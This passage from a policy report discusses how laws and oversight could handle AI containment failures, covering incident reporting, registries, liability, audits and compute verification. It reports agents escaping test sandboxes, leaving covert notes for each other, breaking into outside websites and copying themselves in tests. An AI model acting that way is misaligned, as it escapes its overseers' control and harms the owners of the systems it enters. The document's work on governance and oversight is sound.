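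The amended RAISE Act leads to the same answer as SB 53. The broader version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included the "escape" of a model's weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A copy running for two days outside the laboratory would probably have qualified.

Requiring an injury spares companies from reporting trivial faults. For self-replication, however, it means the report comes too late, because an escape is easiest to deal with while there are few copies and nobody has been harmed. California and New York could fix this by adding one event to their lists: a model running without permission on a computer outside its developer's control. Such events should be rare enough that reporting them all would take little work.

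### Near misses and dangerous test results

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Some of OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet by 26 May, about six and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. None of the laws above would clearly have required OpenAI to report this near miss at that point.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much wider definition. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in tests couldn't reach the internet, the events of 26 May would have been reportable as soon as it recognised them. The proposal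 ties these cases to public release, but it would need to cover internal models too, because both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches happened during OpenAI's own tests.

Near misses are also useful because they are more common than harmful escapes, which makes real changes easier to detect. If laboratories average four harmful escapes a year, there is a 24% chance of two or fewer in a given year even if nothing has changed. A fall from 400 near misses to 200 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, although laboratories might have become less willing to report them. To spare the regulator 400 urgent calls, laboratories could report minor cases in a monthly batch and keep the 24-hour channel for escapes and complete barrier failures.

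Dangerous test results need yet another reporting channel. If a laboratory asks a model to copy itself inside a closed test and it succeeds, nothing has gone wrong. If such results counted as incidents, the laboratory with the most thorough tests would have the worst record. SB 53 sensibly doesn't count deception as an incident when it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The law separately requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers that follow the EU's Code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

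The US federal government has less information. After the Hugging Face breach, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in a letter that the government had "a limited view into the advanced capabilities" of the leading models (ARI, 2026). The group wanted the Trump administration to investigate the breach with independent auditors. An investigation can explain one failure well, but a regulator needs to know about a new ability before a breach to ask for better barriers in time.

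### Employees who report

Staff often see a problem before their company decides to report it. At OpenAI, staff saw agents using the forbidden message board in May and again in June. There is no public evidence that anyone there wanted to alert a regulator but was afraid to. An employee who did would need to know where to report the problem and whether the company could punish them for it.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The same protection applies if they report a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous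 internal reporting channel and send the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

These protections are weakest for early warnings. To be protected in May, an employee worried about a few notes between agents would have had to connect them to a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The new protection would not cover an engineer with no responsibility for safety, or someone working for an outside company that supplies test environments. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but leaving a test connected to the internet isn't necessarily illegal.

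New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but the state's general labour law covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or endangering public safety. The EU's existing whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, and allows them to go straight to a public authority. California could also cover contractors. It could protect anyone who reports an uncontained agent in good faith, without their having to predict a catastrophe.

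### The registry in the October letter

The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter want laboratories to report containment failures to an international body, which would publish the reports later. They say this transparency is necessary "for learning and for accountability" (translated from CNN Chile, *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, 2026). They want governments and experts in AI and security to help design the body. Governments would have to give it legal powers before it could compel anyone to report.

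Accounts of the letter differ on what laboratories would have to report. Alex Riehl of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, writes that the signatories want laboratories to report every security incident involving a containment failure, while CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes a registry of "significant" incidents. The first version would include the invented escape above and many near misses. The second would let laboratories decide that an escape wasn't significant. If the aim is to learn how barriers fail, the registry should include every incident, and its own staff should rank them by severity.

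Publication would come later largely because a report can describe a flaw that hasn't been fixed. If OpenAI had published the flaws in its package service on the first day, it would have helped anyone who wanted to attack other companies that used the same software. Security researchers therefore give the software's maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days.

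A registry could release information in three steps. Within a day or two, it would notify the owners of affected computers and the makers of faulty software. Within a week, it would send other laboratories a confidential warning with enough detail to check their own systems. It would publish a report once the flaw was fixed, or after 90 days at the latest unless an independent panel agreed to a short extension. Without a deadline, a company that preferred to wait could delay publication indefinitely.

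The order also matters to governments. In the Medicare case, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A fixed timetable would have given both sides a date to work towards and made it harder for the government to delay the news.

Laboratories learn from each other's disclosures. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records. If the registry had existed in May and OpenAI had reported the first escape from its sandboxes, Anthropic might have started searching two months sooner.

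### The comparison with aviation

In UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, compares the proposed body to independent air accident investigations, which let a whole industry learn from one airline's mistake. He also told the broadcaster ABC that countries could share reports without all adopting the same regulations, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In aviation, an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, makes preventing further accidents the only purpose of an accident investigation. Investigators don't assign blame, and they publish their findings.

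The United States has a separate system for reporting aviation near misses. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

The comparison with aviation is less helpful for detecting incidents. An airline can't overlook a crash, but an escaped agent may leave only a few lines in a log, and the laboratory that owns the log may be the only one able to recognise them. Air accident investigators also decide for themselves what to examine, whereas METR and Redwood had agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their inquiry. Investigators of AI incidents would need the right to see transcripts, monitoring records and staff messages, and a rule requiring laboratories to keep them.

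Even aviation is less open about computer security than about crashes. In Aviation Week's *Cybersleuths Pinpoint Cockpit Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Ken Munro praises the industry for sharing the lessons of every crash without attribution. But companies may not disclose a security breach if it doesn't threaten safety and no rule requires a report. Kirsty Richardson, who oversees cybersecurity at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, says that people will report what regulation requires them to. This suggests that goodwill alone won't lead AI laboratories to report incidents routinely.

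### Why laboratories might stay silent

A company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, since a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit. One answer is to bar the use of the report as evidence in such lawsuits while still letting victims sue. In the United States, nobody can use an air accident board's report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer could write "we ignored the alarm" without that report being used against the company in a claim for damages. Full immunity would go too far, because if it had covered the Medicare breach, it would have protected OpenAI even though the company waited 29 days. Any protection should therefore depend on reporting on time.

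Reports of new flaws could help attackers, but delaying publication removes most of that risk. The risk is much smaller when the mistake was ordinary. Reading that Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection teaches no new method of attack, and other laboratories could have checked for the same mistake the same day. The registry would itself attract attackers, because it would hold descriptions of unfixed flaws. It could keep those descriptions on computers without a network connection and delete the most sensitive details once the makers had fixed the software. Public reports may also end up in the data that companies use to train new models, which is a reason to leave step-by-step methods out of them permanently.

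Under-reporting is harder to solve, because a missing report looks the same as a quiet year. The registry could estimate how much it was missing by collecting reports from two sources, the laboratories and the owners of affected computers. Suppose that laboratories report 40 incidents, owners report 20, and 10 are on both lists. Laboratories then reported half of the incidents that owners knew about. If they reported half of all incidents, the total would be

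40 × 20 / 10 = 80

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 would be missing from both. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous break-ins will probably be on both, so the true number missing is probably higher. The estimate would be poor if owners rarely noticed anything, as at Services Australia, but a very short list from owners would still be a reason to doubt that the laboratories' figures are complete. California's reporting channel already accepts reports from both the public and developers, so the state could start comparing the two sets of reports.

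## Turning advice into law

Reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. Most of the scientists' advice aims to prevent an escape, and laboratories still follow that part largely by choice. These voluntary precautions are hard to keep up because competing laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to pause for safety work. Each pause costs the laboratory $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost each laboratory $40 billion. A laboratory that pauses alone spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.4 billion, so it ends up $0.6 billion worse off. If all five pause, each spends $1 billion and avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, so each ends up $1 billion better off. But any one of them could still gain $0.6 billion by dropping out. A penalty above $0.6 billion would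 remove that gain, but if the regulator caught only half of those who dropped out, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion.

These figures are invented, and they leave out harm to the public. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for a pause, but it wouldn't change what any laboratory gains by avoiding one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February 2026.

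Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". The risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine he saw little sense in making "unilateral commitments, if competitors are blazing ahead".

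Anthropic also said it had hoped governments would act once a model reached a threshold, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

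An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that Anthropic had specifically warned in it that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A critic who replied to the post on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that it was.

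Both accounts can be true, since the text allowed revision and staff may still have described it as binding. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive won't persuade competitors to hold back. In the example above, a laboratory would have reason to pause only if it expected the other four to pause too and stay paused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the episode also led some outsiders to conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and to ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

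The old policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Lawmakers copied the practice of writing down thresholds and safeguards, but not the promise to stop.

Although Anthropic had dropped the promise nine months earlier, Dario Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this gave the company six more weeks for safety and security work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)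 reports that Amodei presented the essay as the second part of one he had published in September.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delays costly, yet Anthropic's shares rose. Investors evidently don't always punish caution, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause, or to a competitor taking Anthropic's customers during it. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay itself and can end it when it likes.

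### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking other systems
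- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and sees that problems are fixed

The first layer comes closest to what the scientists asked for, because it covers training as well as released products, but the companies can decide what it means in practice. An air gap would satisfy it, and so might the sandboxes that failed in July. The accord doesn't limit copying. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

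Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. A company might still face a case under consumer law if it lied to its customers about having an auditor, but probably not if it openly dismissed its auditor.

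The accord's defenders wanted different things from it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership with making the companies accept responsibility. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a starting point for common standards. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety, so they have a commercial reason to comply. That reason is strongest for failures that customers can see, and they could not see the forbidden message board at OpenAI in May.

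According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If lawmakers do this, the accord will have been useful as a draft that the main companies have already accepted.

### How biologists made their advice binding

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1974 a committee of prominent scientists asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could consider them.

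About 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers and doctors, met at Asilomar in February 1975, with journalists present. They agreed that containment should be part of every experiment's design and should match the estimated risk. They described four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with stricter barriers for higher risks. Some barriers were physical, such as sealed work areas, and others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

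The participants could not force anyone to follow their advice. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned the advice into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. An institution that took NIH money for this kind of research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects with other funding. If it didn't, NIH could suspend or end the institution's grants.

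NIH could not inspect every laboratory, so each institution had to set up its own biosafety committee. A scientist has to describe a planned experiment to the committee, which checks the proposed level of containment and the laboratory's facilities. Under the current guidelines, a committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution.

NIH penalized Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, by withdrawing some of his funding after he gave genetically altered cells to two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. He also lost his position as head of his division.

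The guidelines allowed the research to resume under common rules, and NIH relaxed those rules as evidence accumulated. Lewis, in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, found no documented harm to public health from the technology in the 34 years after the meeting. He doesn't credit containment for this, because the scientists who had thought the risk was small turned out to be right. The record shows that laboratories will accept binding precautions and that regulators can loosen them later, but not how well containment would have worked against something dangerous.

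Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, though NIH invited them to comply voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all researchers there, whoever funded them. Congress considered national legislation but passed none. Lewis thinks the Asilomar meeting helped persuade Congress that scientists could govern themselves, so its success may be one reason no national law covered these companies.

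Lewis also argues that Asilomar succeeded because the organisers confined it to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons, patents and who would profit, because those topics would probably have prevented agreement. Critics later complained that scientists had settled a public matter among themselves. The October 2026 letter on containment is similarly narrow, which may be an advantage.

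#### What carries over to AI companies

AI laboratories can match barriers to risk, as biology laboratories do, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels. A local committee with outside members would also suit a company that runs thousands of tests, since no regulator could examine every test in advance.

The funding condition is much harder to transfer to AI companies. A university biologist who lost NIH support might have had to close the laboratory, but the largest AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, $200 million is 0.5% of one year's revenue. Governments would have to tie the rules to something the companies need more, such as permission to sell their models, or apply them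 to everyone, as Cambridge did.

As with mirror bacteria, the biologists could also agree more easily because no industry yet depended on the work and many of those who had to comply knew one another.

### Tools for binding a company

Lawmakers have several tools for this. They differ in who does the checking and in what happens when a company breaks the rule.

| Tool | Who checks | What they check | What happens on a breach |
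|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or public prosecutor | Whether the company did what the law requires | The company pays, and can often carry on |
| Audit | An outside firm, usually paid by the company | Records and controls, sometimes the barriers themselves | A critical report; penalties need another rule |
| Licence | A regulator, in advance | Whether safeguards are ready | The company can't start, or has to stop |
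| Liability | A court, after someone sues | Whether the company caused harm and, usually, whether it was careless | Damages for the victims |
| Procurement | A customer, such as a government | Whether the company meets the contract's terms | The company loses the contract |

#### Fines

Under article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power in August 2026. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million for each violation. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the European maximum is

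0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

This is 1,200 times the Californian maximum. The company would earn $1.2 billion in about 11 days and $1 million in about 13 minutes.

In the example of the five laboratories, each could gain $0.6 billion by not pausing. If pausing were a legal duty, a fine of $1.2 billion would outweigh that gain as long as the chance of paying it was above 50%. A single $1 million fine would offset almost none of the gain. A Californian prosecutor might count many violations, but it would take 600 to match the gain. Even a small fine may matter to a company that cares about its reputation, because a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

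Fining a company after a copy escapes does not stop the copy from running, however large the fine. Fines therefore work best when they punish companies for missing barriers before a copy escapes, which requires someone to inspect the barriers.

#### Audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois lawmakers chose outside audits in SB 315, and the White House accord also calls for an outside auditor. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could give a clean report to a company whose framework never mentions network connections. To check the precautions in the October letter, the auditor would have to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

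Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. California's register of AI auditors could help if the state removes auditors who do poor work or hide a conflict of interest. A register doesn't make companies hire an auditor, so it needs to be paired with a rule that does, like the one in Illinois. A regulator could go further by assigning an auditor to each company.

Audits can also come at the wrong time. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other on 12 May and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days later. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a 16% chance of arriving between those dates.

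An *embedded evaluator* is an outside expert who works inside a company and can follow tests as they happen. Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They would resemble the outside members of a biosafety committee but would have more time and closer access.

An evaluator would need access to monitoring records, permission to warn a regulator without asking the company, and preferably the power to stop a test. Being present isn't enough, because OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May and June and the tests continued. So far evaluators depend on promises from the companies, which could limit their access or send them away. A law could fix this by requiring large developers to host evaluators and forbidding them to dismiss one for raising an alarm.

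#### Licences

Under a licensing system, a laboratory would have to show that its barriers work before it trained or tested a model above some threshold. The Beijing signatories wanted laboratories to carry this burden of proof. Requiring proof beforehand suits machines that copy themselves, because a mistake may be impossible to undo.

The regulator would need staff who understand the models, and companies would try to hire them away. A slow regulator could delay harmless work, and a complicated application process would favour large companies over small ones. Requiring a licence only for tests that remove a model's safeguards, or only for models that can hack, would keep the number of applications low.

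The most extreme proposal, which Lewis describes, is Martine Rothblatt's treaty to give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce self-replicating nanotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that defences against malicious replicators might themselves need to replicate. If so, that organisation would control the defences as well as the technology.

#### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without a regulator having to foresee how the harm will happen. It does little about near misses. The agent that entered the Medicare website did so little damage that a claim would hardly have been worth bringing. But a model that copied itself around the world could do more damage than the company could pay for, and victims might be unable to prove whose model it was.

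Computer crime laws are poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents, because they generally require someone to have intended the break-in. Two proposals in the US Congress would let people sue when an agent hacks them: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, and the CLAIM Act (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

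Liability can also give the scientists' advice legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and expert recommendations can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. A laboratory that tests a hacking model on a networked computer after October 2026 will find it harder to argue that nobody thought an air gap was necessary.

#### Procurement

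A government can refuse, without a new law, to buy from a laboratory that lacks proper containment, and it can make its terms as specific as it likes. But government contracts are a small part of the largest companies' income, and the government may want something other than safety. In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to end the company's contract unless it allowed unrestricted military use of its models. NDTV's headline links the two events, though the reasons Anthropic gave were about competitors, thresholds and regulation in general.

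In 1976 NIH used grants to spread safety rules, but the federal government has also used funding to discourage state AI laws. An executive order from December 2025 barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What the law requires now

None of the main laws on advanced AI in the EU, California or New York limits the number of copies or requires an air gap. The American laws mostly require companies to disclose their precautions and keep to them, while the EU's law goes beyond disclosure.

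| Law | Limit on copies | Containment | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | None | Developers must reduce systemic risks and secure the model; no specified barrier | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | None | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

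The risks listed in recital 110 of the AI Act include models making copies of themselves or training other models. A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models and their hardware against security failures. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can demand further safeguards or order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

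A regulator could argue from this that testing a hacking model on a connected computer breaks the law. No court has ruled on this. A company could reply that the Act regulates models on the European market, not internal work such as the runs that led to the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own rules, so if it promises an air gap in the framework, it must have one. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons within 30 days. It could drop a promise to pause in the same way. Anthropic also complies with such laws through documents other than its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a separate Frontier Compliance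 Framework, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their use was. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed the ban when it brought the act closer to the law California had since enacted.

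### Whether new rules are needed

In August 2026, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission ranked loss of control over AI among the most serious security risks, but she considers the AI Act sufficient. She pointed out that the Act requires developers to assess risks continuously and maintain safety mechanisms, including after a model enters the market (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

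The Commission has started to use its powers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission has sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some in China, along with guidance on how outside evaluators should test those models. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer or giving false information. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate.

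Her claim is plausible if it means that the Commission has enough legal power over models sold in Europe, but much weaker if it means that companies already know what they must do. An engineer can't tell from the phrase "reduce systemic risks" whether a shared package service may connect to the internet. The Commission could settle that in guidance without amending the Act, and could say explicitly that the duties cover internal tests.

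The US administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", in the words of its March 2026 legislative framework, to promote growth and spare companies a different set of rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. It estimates that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

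That estimate is of little use for judging safety rules for advanced models. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and it depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, whereas SB 53 covers only the few companies that train the very largest models. Those companies can probably cope with a few similar laws.

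The argument for uniformity is stronger. Escaped copies can spread across state borders, so a federal rule makes more sense than fifty separate ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who defends state laws, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But this is a reason to pass a strong federal rule before overriding state laws, since overriding them first would leave the country with fewer protections.

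The administration has also opposed light rules. Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, but would not have limited what they could build. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass the Senate.

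Some in Congress want to go much further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. The FRONTIER Act in the House would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a licence, this power to suspend puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to learn of the danger and act before copies of the model spread.

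Other proposals deal more directly with the scientists' concerns. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write rules for using AI agents securely, with several layers of protection. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when people try to shut it down. Some existing models arguably meet parts of that definition, so it would matter a great deal whether a system had to meet all the criteria or only some. None of these bills, as Crowell & Moring summarise them, would cap the number of copies of a system.

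Anthropic now wants compulsory testing and rules that cover internal models. It has also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies that ask for regulation may sincerely want it and still prefer a version that suits them.

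The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass a law that Trump was willing to sign. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes, so passing a law he vetoed would take at least eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

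## Checking compliance across companies and countries

A law changes what a laboratory does only if outsiders can check whether the laboratory obeys it, which is called *verification*. An American law also doesn't bind a laboratory in China. Researchers have worked out several ways to verify compliance at large computing clusters, though most of the technical ones need equipment that isn't ready. A small model running on ordinary devices is much harder to check.

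### What an outsider could observe

If a treaty limited a laboratory to 1,000 copies of a model, outsiders couldn't count the copies, but they could see signs of the computers that run them. An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so a data centre with 100,000 of them uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes. The power company will know how much electricity the site uses, and satellites can photograph it. Power use gives only a loose upper limit on the number of copies, because the same chips might be training a new model.

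People outside a laboratory cannot tell whether a test machine is kept off the internet. An inspector could follow the cables and try to open a website from inside the test environment, but a technician could connect the machine after the inspector leaves. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could help detect connections made between visits.

If a company hides an incident, outsiders can detect it only if it touched someone else's computers, and even then the owner may not recognise it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August 2026. The department had the forms in its own system, but Anthropic had to tell it that a test model had sent them. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies they had a duty to report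 such incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the announcement stated no penalty and no way of checking compliance. The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations.

Small models leave the fewest traces. If they ran on a botnet of two million household devices, the power use would appear on two million separate electricity bills, and no cloud company would have an account to check.

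### How the methods work

| Method | Could detect | Would miss | Secrets it exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Large rentals by barred or unidentified customers | Small rentals, stolen accounts, privately owned chips | Who rents computing power and who owns the renter | In force for some rentals under US export rules |
| Reports of training runs | Large runs that developers declare | Undeclared runs, and copying after training | Size and timing of new models | Compulsory in the EU; no shared way to check across borders |
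| Checks in or beside chips | Moved chips and large undeclared jobs | Chips without the equipment | Possibly code, data and weights | Mostly research |
| On-site inspectors | Missing chips and open connections | Hidden sites, and changes between visits | Size and layout of data centres | Possible now, but no AI treaty gives access |
| Insiders | Almost anything that staff know about | Secrets that few people share | Whatever the insider knows | Possible now, with patchy protection |

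#### Customer checks

A cloud company can ask customers who they are, who owns them and what they want to run, and refuse those who won't answer. This would make it harder for an escaped copy to rent a server, as would a register of agents.

The largest scheme of this kind has a different purpose: to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Under a US rule of 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to ship such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give a company based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask data centres about their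 customers. If a data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its work among them.

The threshold is far too high to catch a self-copying system. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and would fit on two H100s, so a customer could run 375 copies at once without reaching the threshold. Ownership checks also miss an agent that uses a password stolen from an honest customer.

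The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia plans a simpler measure. Its trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and each figure can be used to check the other. A site that declares 750 chips should use about one megawatt, so if it uses five megawatts, it may have more than 3,500 chips.

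#### Reports of training runs

The Beijing signatories wanted developers to register large training runs. The EU already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations. Training is easier to monitor than copying because it needs so many chips at once. The time it takes is

time = operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

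An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and 750 chips would need more than ten years.

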